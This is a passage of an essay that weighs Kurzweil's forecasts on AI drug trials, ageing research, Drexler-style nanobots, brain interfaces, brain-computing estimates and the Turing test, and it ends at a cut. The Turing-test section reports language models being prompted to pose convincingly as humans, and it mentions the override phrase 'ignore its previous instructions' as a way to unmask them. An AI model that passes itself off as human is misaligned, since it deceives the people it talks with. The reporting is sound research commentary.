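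Kurzweil expects that by 2030 researchers will speed up slow clinical trials by running them on simulated patients. Researchers already use AI at an earlier stage, to choose what a drug should act on and to design the molecule. The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI for both steps and says it went from choosing the target to choosing the molecule in about 18 months.

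The results of a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and dose, appeared in June 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but with such small groups the true benefit could be far smaller. The company had chosen the molecule more than four years before these results, and a larger trial was still to come.

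The drug REC-994 also shows why trials need time. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and identified the drug as a possible treatment for a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a 62-person trial, brain scans after a year of treatment hinted at a benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first stage of human testing, which mainly checks safety. This was well above the industry average. About 40 per cent passed the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, and that was close to average. The sample was small, but the result is what one would expect if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but had not yet added much to people's understanding of disease.

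As of 2025, Deloitte found no sign that AI had made drug development cheaper or faster across the industry, and thought AI was probably adding to the cost. Its figures cover only 20 large companies, and many drugs that AI helped to discover are still too early in testing to affect the figures. In its 16-year review, Deloitte also says that every edition of its survey named some technology, such as genomics or personalised medicine, as a possible solution, and that each took longer to help than optimists expected.

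Regulators have begun to accept some simulation. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method that uses a model to predict how each trial patient would do on a placebo, so that researchers need fewer people in the control group. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, partly by using computer models.

Neither change comes close to replacing human trials. A model can learn how untreated patients fare because hospitals and past trials have recorded thousands of them. A new drug has no such records, and predicting its effects would require a model of the body detailed enough to reveal harm that nobody had thought to look for. If researchers had simulated torcetrapib using what they knew in 2006, they would probably have predicted fewer heart attacks. Scannell also argues that experiments that are bad at identifying good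 drugs will not produce the reliable data that an accurate AI needs.

AI could still overcome this by helping researchers run better experiments, and Kurzweil's date of 2030 has not arrived. But in 2025 and 2026, AI saved time mainly before human trials began.

### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Curing diseases one at a time would extend life far less than Kurzweil needs. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. On this pattern, a person of 50 with a 0.4 per cent chance of dying this year can expect to live about 31 more years. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in many rich countries, would add about three years. Slowing ageing so that the risk doubled every 16 years instead would add about 17 years.

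In 2005 Kurzweil took encouragement from worms that lived six times as long as normal after researchers changed the genes controlling their insulin and sex hormones. Effects in mammals are much smaller. Mice that cannot respond to growth hormone, which acts through a related system, live up to about 50% longer than normal. Some people in Ecuador have a similar mutation. A 2011 study of 99 of them found no diabetes and almost no cancer, yet they did not live unusually long. This evidence comes from only one mutation, but it suggests that protection from two major diseases of old age does not necessarily lengthen life.

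Drugs can delay death in mice and perhaps slow their ageing. In 2009 researchers gave rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take, to mice already about 20 months old. The age by which 90 per cent of them had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. De Grey had hoped for much larger gains by 2014. In 2023 his foundation was still pursuing them, with an experiment that combined four treatments in 1,000 middle-aged mice.

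Human evidence is weaker still. One of de Grey's seven strategies is to remove "senescent" cells, which have stopped dividing and can harm nearby cells. Unity Biotechnology tested a drug of this kind in 183 people with arthritis of the knee and reported in 2020 that it relieved pain no better than a placebo. In 2015 researchers proposed giving metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 older people for six years to see whether it delays several diseases of ageing together. Ten years later they were still trying to raise the money, partly because no company can expect to profit much from a drug whose patent has expired.

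The boldest approach is partial reprogramming, which briefly activates Yamanaka's genes in the hope of making cells younger without turning them into stem cells. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard reported that three of the four genes had restored some sight in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, to begin the first human trial, in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The company plans to inject one eye with a virus carrying the three genes, which would be active only while the patient takes a common antibiotic.

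The trial mainly tests safety. The treatment could restore some sight, which would be a major advance for people with these diseases, but treating one eye cannot show whether the method lengthens life. Using it throughout the body would be much more dangerous. When researchers switched on all four of Yamanaka's genes throughout the bodies of mice, many developed tumours.

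## Nanotechnology: assemblers, nanobots and the dispute over feasibility

Kurzweil's third bridge and his nanotechnology revolution both depend on machines that nobody has built. Kurzweil took the idea for these machines from Drexler, who traced it to a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959.

### From Feynman to Drexler

Feynman's *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the published version of his talk, argues that the laws of physics allow people to arrange matter atom by atom. Feynman suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones. He also passed on a friend's idea that a patient might swallow a tiny mechanical surgeon, which would travel to the heart and operate on a faulty valve. Many people now treat the talk as the origin of nanotechnology, but Toumey's *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008) questions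 how much influence it had. Scientists seldom cited it in its first twenty years.

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed building up from molecules instead. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins, then make machines out of them, and finally use those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials. Drexler argued that anyone who thought this impossible would have to say which step must fail.

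The first step, designing proteins, has gone well. In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein folds, which seemed to rule out designing one. Drexler replied that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably, and that a chain of 1,000 amino acids allows about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. He was right, and the biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not occur in nature. The last step is still unproved, because no protein machine has built a rigid machine out of diamond or a similar material.

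In *Engines of Creation* (1986, later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), Drexler called the second-generation machines assemblers. He wrote that they could bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern" and would arrive in ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036. He set out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis.

### How positional assembly would work

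Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. If a large molecule has a hundred similar hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can rarely replace just one of them. An assembler would choose the atom by its position. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe how Drexler's 1992 design would do this:

1. Small organic molecules enter the factory in solution. Sorting devices pick out the right ones and turn them all the same way round.
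2. Each molecular tool receives a few reactive atoms at one end and has a handle at the other.
3. A mechanical arm presses the tool against a chosen spot on the object under construction. The atoms bond to the object and leave the tool.
4. The arm takes a fresh tool, moves to the next spot and repeats the operation.
5. Larger machines join the finished blocks into bigger blocks. After ten stages the product is big enough to hold.

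Heat makes every part vibrate, so the arm has to be stiff enough to reach the right atom. The typical wobble of its tip is

√(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so this is accurate enough. With a hundredth of the stiffness, the wobble is ten times as large and the arm could hit the wrong atom. That is why Drexler drew short, thick arms and wanted materials stiffer than protein.

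Drexler expected each arm to perform about a million operations per second. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one arm adding one atom per operation would take 1.6 trillion years. To finish in an hour, a factory would need about 14 million billion arms. People could not build that many by hand, so the plan requires machines that build other machines, the ability that alarmed Joy. The one-kilogram factory Drexler designed would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also copy itself in that time.

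### Nanobots for the blood and brain

Kurzweil's nanobots are one possible product of such a factory. In an interview with IT World Canada from about the time of *Fantastic Voyage*, he said they were "about 20 years away", or around 2025. He now expects them in the 2030s. Some would travel in the bloodstream, destroy germs and cancer cells, repair DNA errors and clear away toxins and debris. Others, in the brain's capillaries, would communicate with neurons and add to the person's intelligence. He expected the non-biological part of human intelligence to overtake the biological part in the 2020s and to predominate by the 2030s.

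The most detailed design for a medical nanobot is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell by Robert Freitas, whose figure for copying time Kurzweil used in his estimate of runaway nanobots. *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002), an article on Kurzweil's website, describes a hollow diamond sphere that stores oxygen and carbon dioxide under pressure.

| | Red blood cell | Respirocyte |
|---|---|---|
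| Size | Disc 7.8 micrometres wide | Sphere 1 micrometre wide |
| Oxygen molecules it can hold | About 1.1 billion | About 1.5 billion |
| Share the tissues can use | 25 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Storage pressure | Equivalent to 0.51 atmospheres | 1,000 atmospheres |
| Number that supplies an average man | 28.5 trillion | 5.36 trillion |

Each sphere would consist of 18 billion atoms in exact positions. Twelve pumping stations around its middle would burn sugar from the blood and turn rotors whose pockets each fit one kind of molecule. The rotors would load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues, and do the reverse with carbon dioxide. A computer about as powerful as one from 1960 would control them, and a doctor could send it commands as pulses of pressure through the body.

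Freitas calculated that an injection of 5.6 cubic centimetres, about a teaspoon, could do the work of all the patient's red cells. A litre, containing 954 trillion devices, would let a resting person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. This arithmetic is sound, because that many respirocytes would hold about 54 litres of oxygen at normal pressure and a resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre per minute. That gives 3.6 hours before counting the oxygen already in the blood.

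His safety analysis is less convincing because it mostly considers one fault at a time. He points out that a single device jammed at full power would give off only 7.3 picowatts of heat, which would not warm the blood. But if a programming error jammed all 954 trillion devices at once, they would give off about 7 kilowatts, more than two electric kettles, until they ran short of fuel.

Freitas wrote in 2001 that machines of this kind might become possible in 10 to 30 years, or between 2011 and 2031. He assumed that someone would first invent a way to build them. The best-known dispute in the field was over whether anyone could.

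### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but came to think that assemblers were impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he wrote that people would "never" see Drexler's robots.

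Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction typically involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. He argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom, and that the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms themselves. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the machine could not release it in the right place.

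Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a feature in Chemical & Engineering News, reprints it with three more letters between the two men. Drexler called the fingers a straw man. He had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers to hold them. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

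Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked how a nanobot would obtain its enzymes and replace damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment and keep them apart otherwise, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote in his last letter that simply pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make "a very, very short list".

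Smalley overstated his case. In the 1980s the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown that many enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another in the gap, by mechanical force alone, so stickiness does not always prevent a machine from placing an atom.

These experiments are still a long way from an assembler. In 2008 another team in Japan took about an hour and a half to write the letters "Si" in 12 atoms at room temperature, which is about 450 million times slower per atom than one of Drexler's arms would be. The team also worked on a flat surface and built nothing in three dimensions.

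Drexler did not demonstrate a working set of reactions either. In 2008 Freitas and Ralph Merkle partly answered Smalley's point about the short list. Using quantum-mechanical calculations, they found that a set of nine tools could build diamond and make more of the same tools. Nobody has built the full set, and calculations for separate reactions cannot show how often a factory with trillions of parts would break down.

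The two men also disagreed about what Drexler had claimed. Drexler said that his proposal did not include a universal assembler capable of making any possible object, according to notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). He had acknowledged limits in his 1986 book, but under the heading "Universal Assemblers" he also promised "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Smalley therefore had some reason to read the claim as very broad.

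Kurzweil sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). He predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to overcome disease and poverty, and objected that Smalley was denying its dangers along with its benefits. But Drexler's final answer supports Kurzweil only in part, because it relies on a dry, sealed factory to avoid the chemistry of water, and a nanobot has to work in blood.

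### Heat, water and soft machines

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, addressed this problem in a 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He agreed that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them. But he doubted that engineers could build them like ordinary machines, with rigid gears and bearings, because matter behaves differently at that scale in a warm liquid.

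One difference is random motion. Water molecules constantly strike a small object from all sides, and in t seconds they move a sphere of radius r a typical distance of

√(kTt/πηr),

where η is the viscosity of the liquid. In water at body temperature, a sphere one micrometre wide drifts about 2 micrometres in a second, twice its own width. A sphere a tenth as wide drifts about 6 micrometres, or 60 times its width. The smaller the robot, the harder it is to keep it in one place or steer it.

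Surfaces also become very sticky at the nanoscale. A small object has a large surface for its volume, so forces that barely affect a car engine can jam a tiny gear. In the blood, proteins cover almost any foreign particle within seconds. Jones noted that biology uses both effects. Its machines are soft, change shape as molecules hit them, and assemble themselves because matching surfaces stick together.

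A sealed case would protect a robot's gears from the blood, and stiff parts would limit their vibration. But the respirocyte cannot be completely sealed, because its rotors have to face the blood to collect oxygen. Proteins could clog the rotors' pockets. Freitas cited early tests suggesting that the body tolerates diamond surfaces well, but they did not involve moving parts.

Jones and Drexler agree more about the next step than about the final result. Open Philanthropy names both men among those who expect more progress from molecules that assemble themselves in solution than from moving single atoms with a microscope. Drexler sees self-assembly as a route to hard, dry machines, while Jones thinks soft machines are the more plausible result.

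The US National Research Council took neither side when it reviewed the question for Congress in 2006. Its committee found that researchers could calculate the theoretical performance of Drexler's systems, but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions the systems would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. Its judgement was still fair in late 2026, because nobody had built even a simple version of the factory.

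### Devices that exist

Researchers have meanwhile made many small medical devices, some of which they call nanorobots or microrobots. These five include the closest to Kurzweil's description.

| Device | Size | Power | Control | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid nanoparticle | About 100 nanometres | None | Chemistry of its surface | People |
| DNA tube carrying a clotting agent | 90 by 19 nanometres | None | Opens when it binds to a protein in tumour blood vessels | Mice |
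| Cell-electronics hybrid | About 10 micrometres | Near-infrared light from outside | An immune cell carries it to inflamed tissue | Mice |
| Robot with its own computer | 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres | Light | Program in its memory | A dish of liquid, no animals |
| Magnetic capsule | 1 to 2 millimetres | Magnetic fields from outside | An operator steers it, using X-rays | Pigs and sheep |

Lipid nanoparticles, which are particles of fat, carry some gene-silencing drugs to the liver, and billions of people have received them in COVID-19 vaccines. They do not steer, so they are hard to get to other organs. Other nanoparticles are also hard to deliver. In 2016 researchers reviewed ten years of animal studies and found that a median of 0.7 per cent of the injected particles reached the tumour.

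In DNA origami, researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into a chosen shape. In 2018 a Chinese and American team used the method to make tubes with a blood-clotting enzyme inside. Each tube had a single response, which was to open once, in the blood vessels of tumours in mice. The enzyme then cut off the tumours' blood supply and slowed their growth.

That year, researchers in Munich also built a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long and used electric fields to swing it into position within milliseconds. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, asked whether this was a step toward a nanofactory. The arm gives scientists control over position at the right scale, but it bends easily and has to stay in liquid. It fits the early part of Drexler's plan and Jones's idea of a soft machine equally well.

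Researchers at MIT reported the cell-electronics hybrid in November 2025. They attached tiny solar cells to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the barrier that keeps most substances out of the brain and settled in an inflamed area. When the researchers shone near-infrared light from outside the head, the devices stimulated nearby neurons. The method avoids surgery, but the devices rely on living cells to navigate and cannot run a program.

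The robot that comes closest to operating autonomously was built by teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, who described it in December 2025. It has solar cells, a computer, a temperature sensor and electrodes that push it through liquid by moving charged particles around it. In tests it measured temperature to within about a third of a degree and reported the result by wiggling in a code that the researchers read through a microscope. It runs on about 75 billionths of a watt.

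This robot is much too big for Kurzweil's purposes. It is 200 micrometres wide, while the average capillary is 8 micrometres wide, and it has nearly six million times the volume of a respirocyte. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about four in each dimension every decade. At that rate, the robot would take 23 years to shrink to the width of an average capillary, reaching it in the late 2040s. His trend may not apply to a single laboratory device, but it does not support his date in the 2030s.

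Cost is another obstacle. The researchers estimate that their robots could cost about a penny each. At that price, the 5.36 trillion robots in Freitas's small dose would cost about $54 billion, so nanobots need something like Drexler's factory even if engineers find another way to design the robots.

The magnetic capsule that a team at ETH Zurich presented in November 2025 is the closest to use in hospitals. Doctors would release it from a catheter, guide it to a blood clot with magnets, then heat it magnetically so that its gel dissolves and releases a drug. In models of human blood vessels, it delivered the drug to the right place in more than 95 per cent of tests. It could make stroke treatment safer, but a person steers it, and it is about a thousand times as wide as a respirocyte.

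### Joining the brain to the cloud

Kurzweil's planned link between the brain and remote computers also depends on nanobots. The brain-computer interfaces of 2026 are much more limited. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has implanted chips in people with paralysis, who use them to control computers by thought.

Neuralink's first implant has 1,024 electrodes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or roughly 84 million for each electrode. The implant mainly reads signals about intended movement, while Kurzweil's link would have to read far more of the brain and send information back in a form that the person experiences as thought. Nobody knows how the brain encodes most thoughts, so smaller hardware alone would not be enough.

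Surgery is a further barrier. In *The mind becomes readable*, Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, cites a 2024 survey in which only one person in five would consider a brain implant. He predicts that interfaces without surgery will be part of daily life by the end of the decade. His best evidence is a study by Meta and several European laboratories, which used a scanner outside the head to work out what people were typing. After training on 90 hours of recordings, the system got 61 per cent of words right. That is impressive, but it decodes words that people are already typing, and scanners of this kind usually fill a shielded room.

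Subsense, the four-year-old company that Kurzweil began advising in September 2026, hopes to use nanoparticles to avoid surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that users would inhale the particles through the nose. The company says magnetic coils in a cap would then direct them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the launch, it showed a non-working model of the cap. It had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice.

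Subsense (2026) presents its project as a step toward the nanobots that Kurzweil described in 2003 as "a significant improvement" on surgical implants, and acknowledges that it has not begun human trials. Independent research supports part of its plan. In 2021 researchers changed the behaviour of mice by injecting nanoparticles directly into their brains and activating them with a magnetic field. But usually only a small fraction of what an animal inhales through the nose reaches the brain, and such particles are harder to use for reading neurons than for stimulating them.

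Even if all of Subsense's plans worked, its particles would not be nanobots in Kurzweil's sense, because they would have no computer or motor and the cap would steer them. The company intends to start with medical uses and sell to consumers later, so it would first have to show in human trials that the particles are safe to leave in the brain or that doctors can remove them.

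## Robotics: the forecast of strong AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast of strong AI has held up much better than his forecast of nanobots, although developers have approached strong AI in a way he did not expect. He gave his reasons for the forecast in *Bet 1* (2002), a wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He argued that machines would need hardware as powerful as the brain and software that matched its methods, and he considered the software harder.

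### The brain's computing power

Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of how many calculations the brain performs per second:

| Book | Estimate | How he reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second |
| 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Scaled up from working models of small parts of the brain, then raised to be cautious |
| 2024 | 10¹⁴ | The 1999 method, but with neurons firing about once per second |

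In 2005, Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain partly from Lloyd Watts's simulation of how people locate sounds, which needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain areas involved contain about a thousandth of all neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. A simulation of part of the cerebellum needed 10⁴ calculations per second for each neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. He settled on 10¹⁶ for matching the brain's abilities and thought copying one particular person's brain in full detail would take 10¹⁹.

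In 2024 Kurzweil pointed out that 200 firings per second is close to a neuron's maximum, and that research since 2005 had found average rates nearer to one per second. An estimate based on the brain's energy use is lower, at 0.29.

In 1999, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the processing power of a brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by about 2019. That was too early. In 2019, a graphics card at roughly that price performed about 10¹³ calculations per second, a fifteen-hundredth of his figure, although the largest supercomputers had passed that figure by 2013. If the price-performance that Honigmann gives for 2023 keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2035. On the same assumptions, it bought 10¹⁴ by about the end of 2024.

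The new estimate therefore brought the date forward by about ten years and made up for hardware that had improved more slowly than he forecast. The revision helped his forecast, but he had called the old figure "conservatively high" as early as 2002. The computing power needed to match the brain remains very uncertain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations per second was more likely than not enough, but that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

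Learning also requires computation, which Kurzweil left out of his hardware argument. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It performs about two calculations per parameter for each token it produces. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 4 × 10¹³ calculations per second, close to Kurzweil's latest estimate for the brain. But training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which a brain working at 10¹⁴ per second would need 12,000 years to perform. Kurzweil could ignore this computation because he expected engineers to copy a design that evolution had already worked out, but developers who started without that design needed data centres to train their models.

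### The plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil expected engineers to develop the software for strong AI by reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners would record how neurons connect and signal, and researchers would work out what each region computes. They could then write programs that did the same job with about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate every neuron. He said in 2002 that researchers had already done this for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected scanners the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries between 2022 and 2027, but thought the plan could succeed without them.

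Kurzweil believed the brain's initial design was simple enough to recover because he estimated that the genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, so the genome must instead set up a process in which the brain wires itself, partly at random and partly in response to experience.

Kurzweil's timetable assumed rapid progress in scanning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 claims that the resolution of brain-scanning tools and the amount of data were each doubling every year. Scanning of living people has improved much more slowly. In 2005, functional MRI commonly divided the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres wide. A research scanner that a Berkeley team described in 2023 reached about 0.4 millimetres. By volume, resolution doubled fewer than nine times in those 18 years, and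 each cube still contains thousands of neurons.

Researchers get much finer detail from dead brains, which they cut into very thin slices and photograph with electron microscopes. They use the images to make a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. The first nearly complete connectome, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. The connectome of an adult fruit fly, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The largest mouse map, from 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain, and contains some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

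Between the worm and fly maps, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so at that pace a complete human map would take about another 80 years. Even if the number doubled every year, the map would not be complete until about 2043. Two maps are weak evidence of a trend, and better microscopes could quickly increase the pace, but a human connectome by 2029 is very unlikely.

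A wiring diagram also explains only part of how a brain works. Forty years after researchers mapped the worm's neurons, nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything it does. But in 2024 researchers turned the fly's connectome into a simple computer model and correctly predicted many of the neurons that control feeding and grooming. This supports Kurzweil's view that people can learn what a circuit does from its connections, at least in a small brain.

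In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. He later founded the European Union's Human Brain Project, the most expensive attempt to build a brain in software, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and research software, but no working simulation of a human brain.

### Learning from text

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network designed for translation. Companies train very large transformers to predict the next token in huge collections of text, then use examples and feedback to make them more useful. Language models did not come from brain scans, though neuroscience helped at an earlier stage. Artificial neurons go back to a 1943 model of real ones, and some image-recognition networks borrow an idea from studies of the visual cortex. AI now helps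 brain mapping more than the reverse, because the teams that mapped fly and mouse brain tissue used neural networks to trace the cells.

Kurzweil got another part of the software argument right. He wrote in 2002 that an AI would need an education, as a child does, and would get it by reading all human literature and millions of websites. He also expected a fairly simple initial design to gain most of its complexity through learning. Both points describe language models well, but he was wrong to think that the initial design would have to come from the brain.

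If strong AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will have been right, since he named an event and a date that people could check. That won't show that his method works. If a doctor predicts that a drug will cure a patient within a week, and the patient recovers without taking it, the drug gets no credit. Kurzweil could reply that he extended trends in computing, and that cheaper computing did make large neural networks possible. That is a fair defence of his hardware argument, but not of his claim that brain scanning was advancing fast enough to supply the software.

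Kurzweil's later forecasts also depend on how strong AI is built. He originally expected that engineers who had built it would already understand the brain in great detail, and could use that knowledge to connect brains to computers in the 2030s and back them up in the 2040s. Developers who train networks on text learn little about how a particular person's brain stores memories. Strong AI might help neuroscientists find out, but they would still have to do most of the work.

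### The Turing test and the wager with Kapor

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and proposed a game instead. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

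Turing left most of the details of his test open. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot had passed because it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. It had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes in English. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it would have won him his bet.

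He and Kapor had agreed on a much harder test. Their wager was the first bet on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

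1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
3. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

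A session includes at least three trials, but the rules do not state how many the computer has to pass. If the computer were a perfect imitation, so that the judges could only rank the contestants at random, it would meet the ranking condition in about 56 per cent of trials. Over three trials, it would have a 92 per cent chance of meeting the condition at least once, but only an 18 per cent chance of meeting it every time. The committee would have to set the required number of passes before a session began.

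Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a machine without a body, feelings or senses could not have human experiences, and that a clever judge would expose it by asking about them. He also thought Kurzweil's plan to educate a machine with books would fail, because people learn mostly by experience and much of what they know is tacit and has never been written down. Kurzweil answered that a competent judge can touch on every part of human knowledge in conversation, so tricks would not be enough.

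### Results of recent Turing tests

The best evidence on Kapor's objection comes from an experiment first reported in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, one participant messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

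Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games, and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 per cent, so most of them were paying attention. Some picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

These results depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers had told both models to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the prompt only gave some background information and asked the models to convince the interrogator they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of games and Llama 38 per cent.

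The results weakened Kapor's objection. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machines, probably because people have written so much about love, weather and other things they experience. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. But most of them made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Kapor had imagined the machine facing "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and few of these interrogators fit that description.

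The experiment does not settle the wager, because its conditions were much easier for the machine:

| | Jones and Bergen | The wager |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes shared between two witnesses | 2 hours with each of four contestants |
| Interrogators | Students and online workers | Three judges whom the committee selects |
| Opponents | One person | Three people |
| To pass | Interrogators do no better than chance | Fool two of three judges and match or outrank two of the people |

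Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with a 15-minute limit. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of games. Llama's success rate among online workers fell from 65 per cent in the short test to 56 per cent in the long one. Chance could explain that drop, but two hours might still make a real difference. The researchers suggest tests of an hour or more, with expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

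Other tests had similar results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. Players were right 60 per cent of the time when their partner was a machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish researchers expected their language and culture to help judges detect a model. After 36 games, 47 per cent of the final verdicts were right and 44 per cent were wrong. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

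Kurzweil has consistently wanted a longer test. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, he said he did not think 15 minutes would be enough. Anyone on the committee can call for an early session by raising the money for it, and a final one is due in 2029. The bet was still open in late 2026. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass before 2030, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

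A win for Kurzweil would not prove that the machine had strong AI in his sense. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Interrogators were often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so machines now have to hide what they know, and a program could fail because it was too good at mathematics.

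The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a different test in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). A judge would give a machine or a skilled professional several days of work on a computer with internet access, and the machine would pass if it did the work as well as the professional. This test is closer to Kurzweil's definition of AGI than a conversational test, although it leaves out physical work.

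### AI in late 2026

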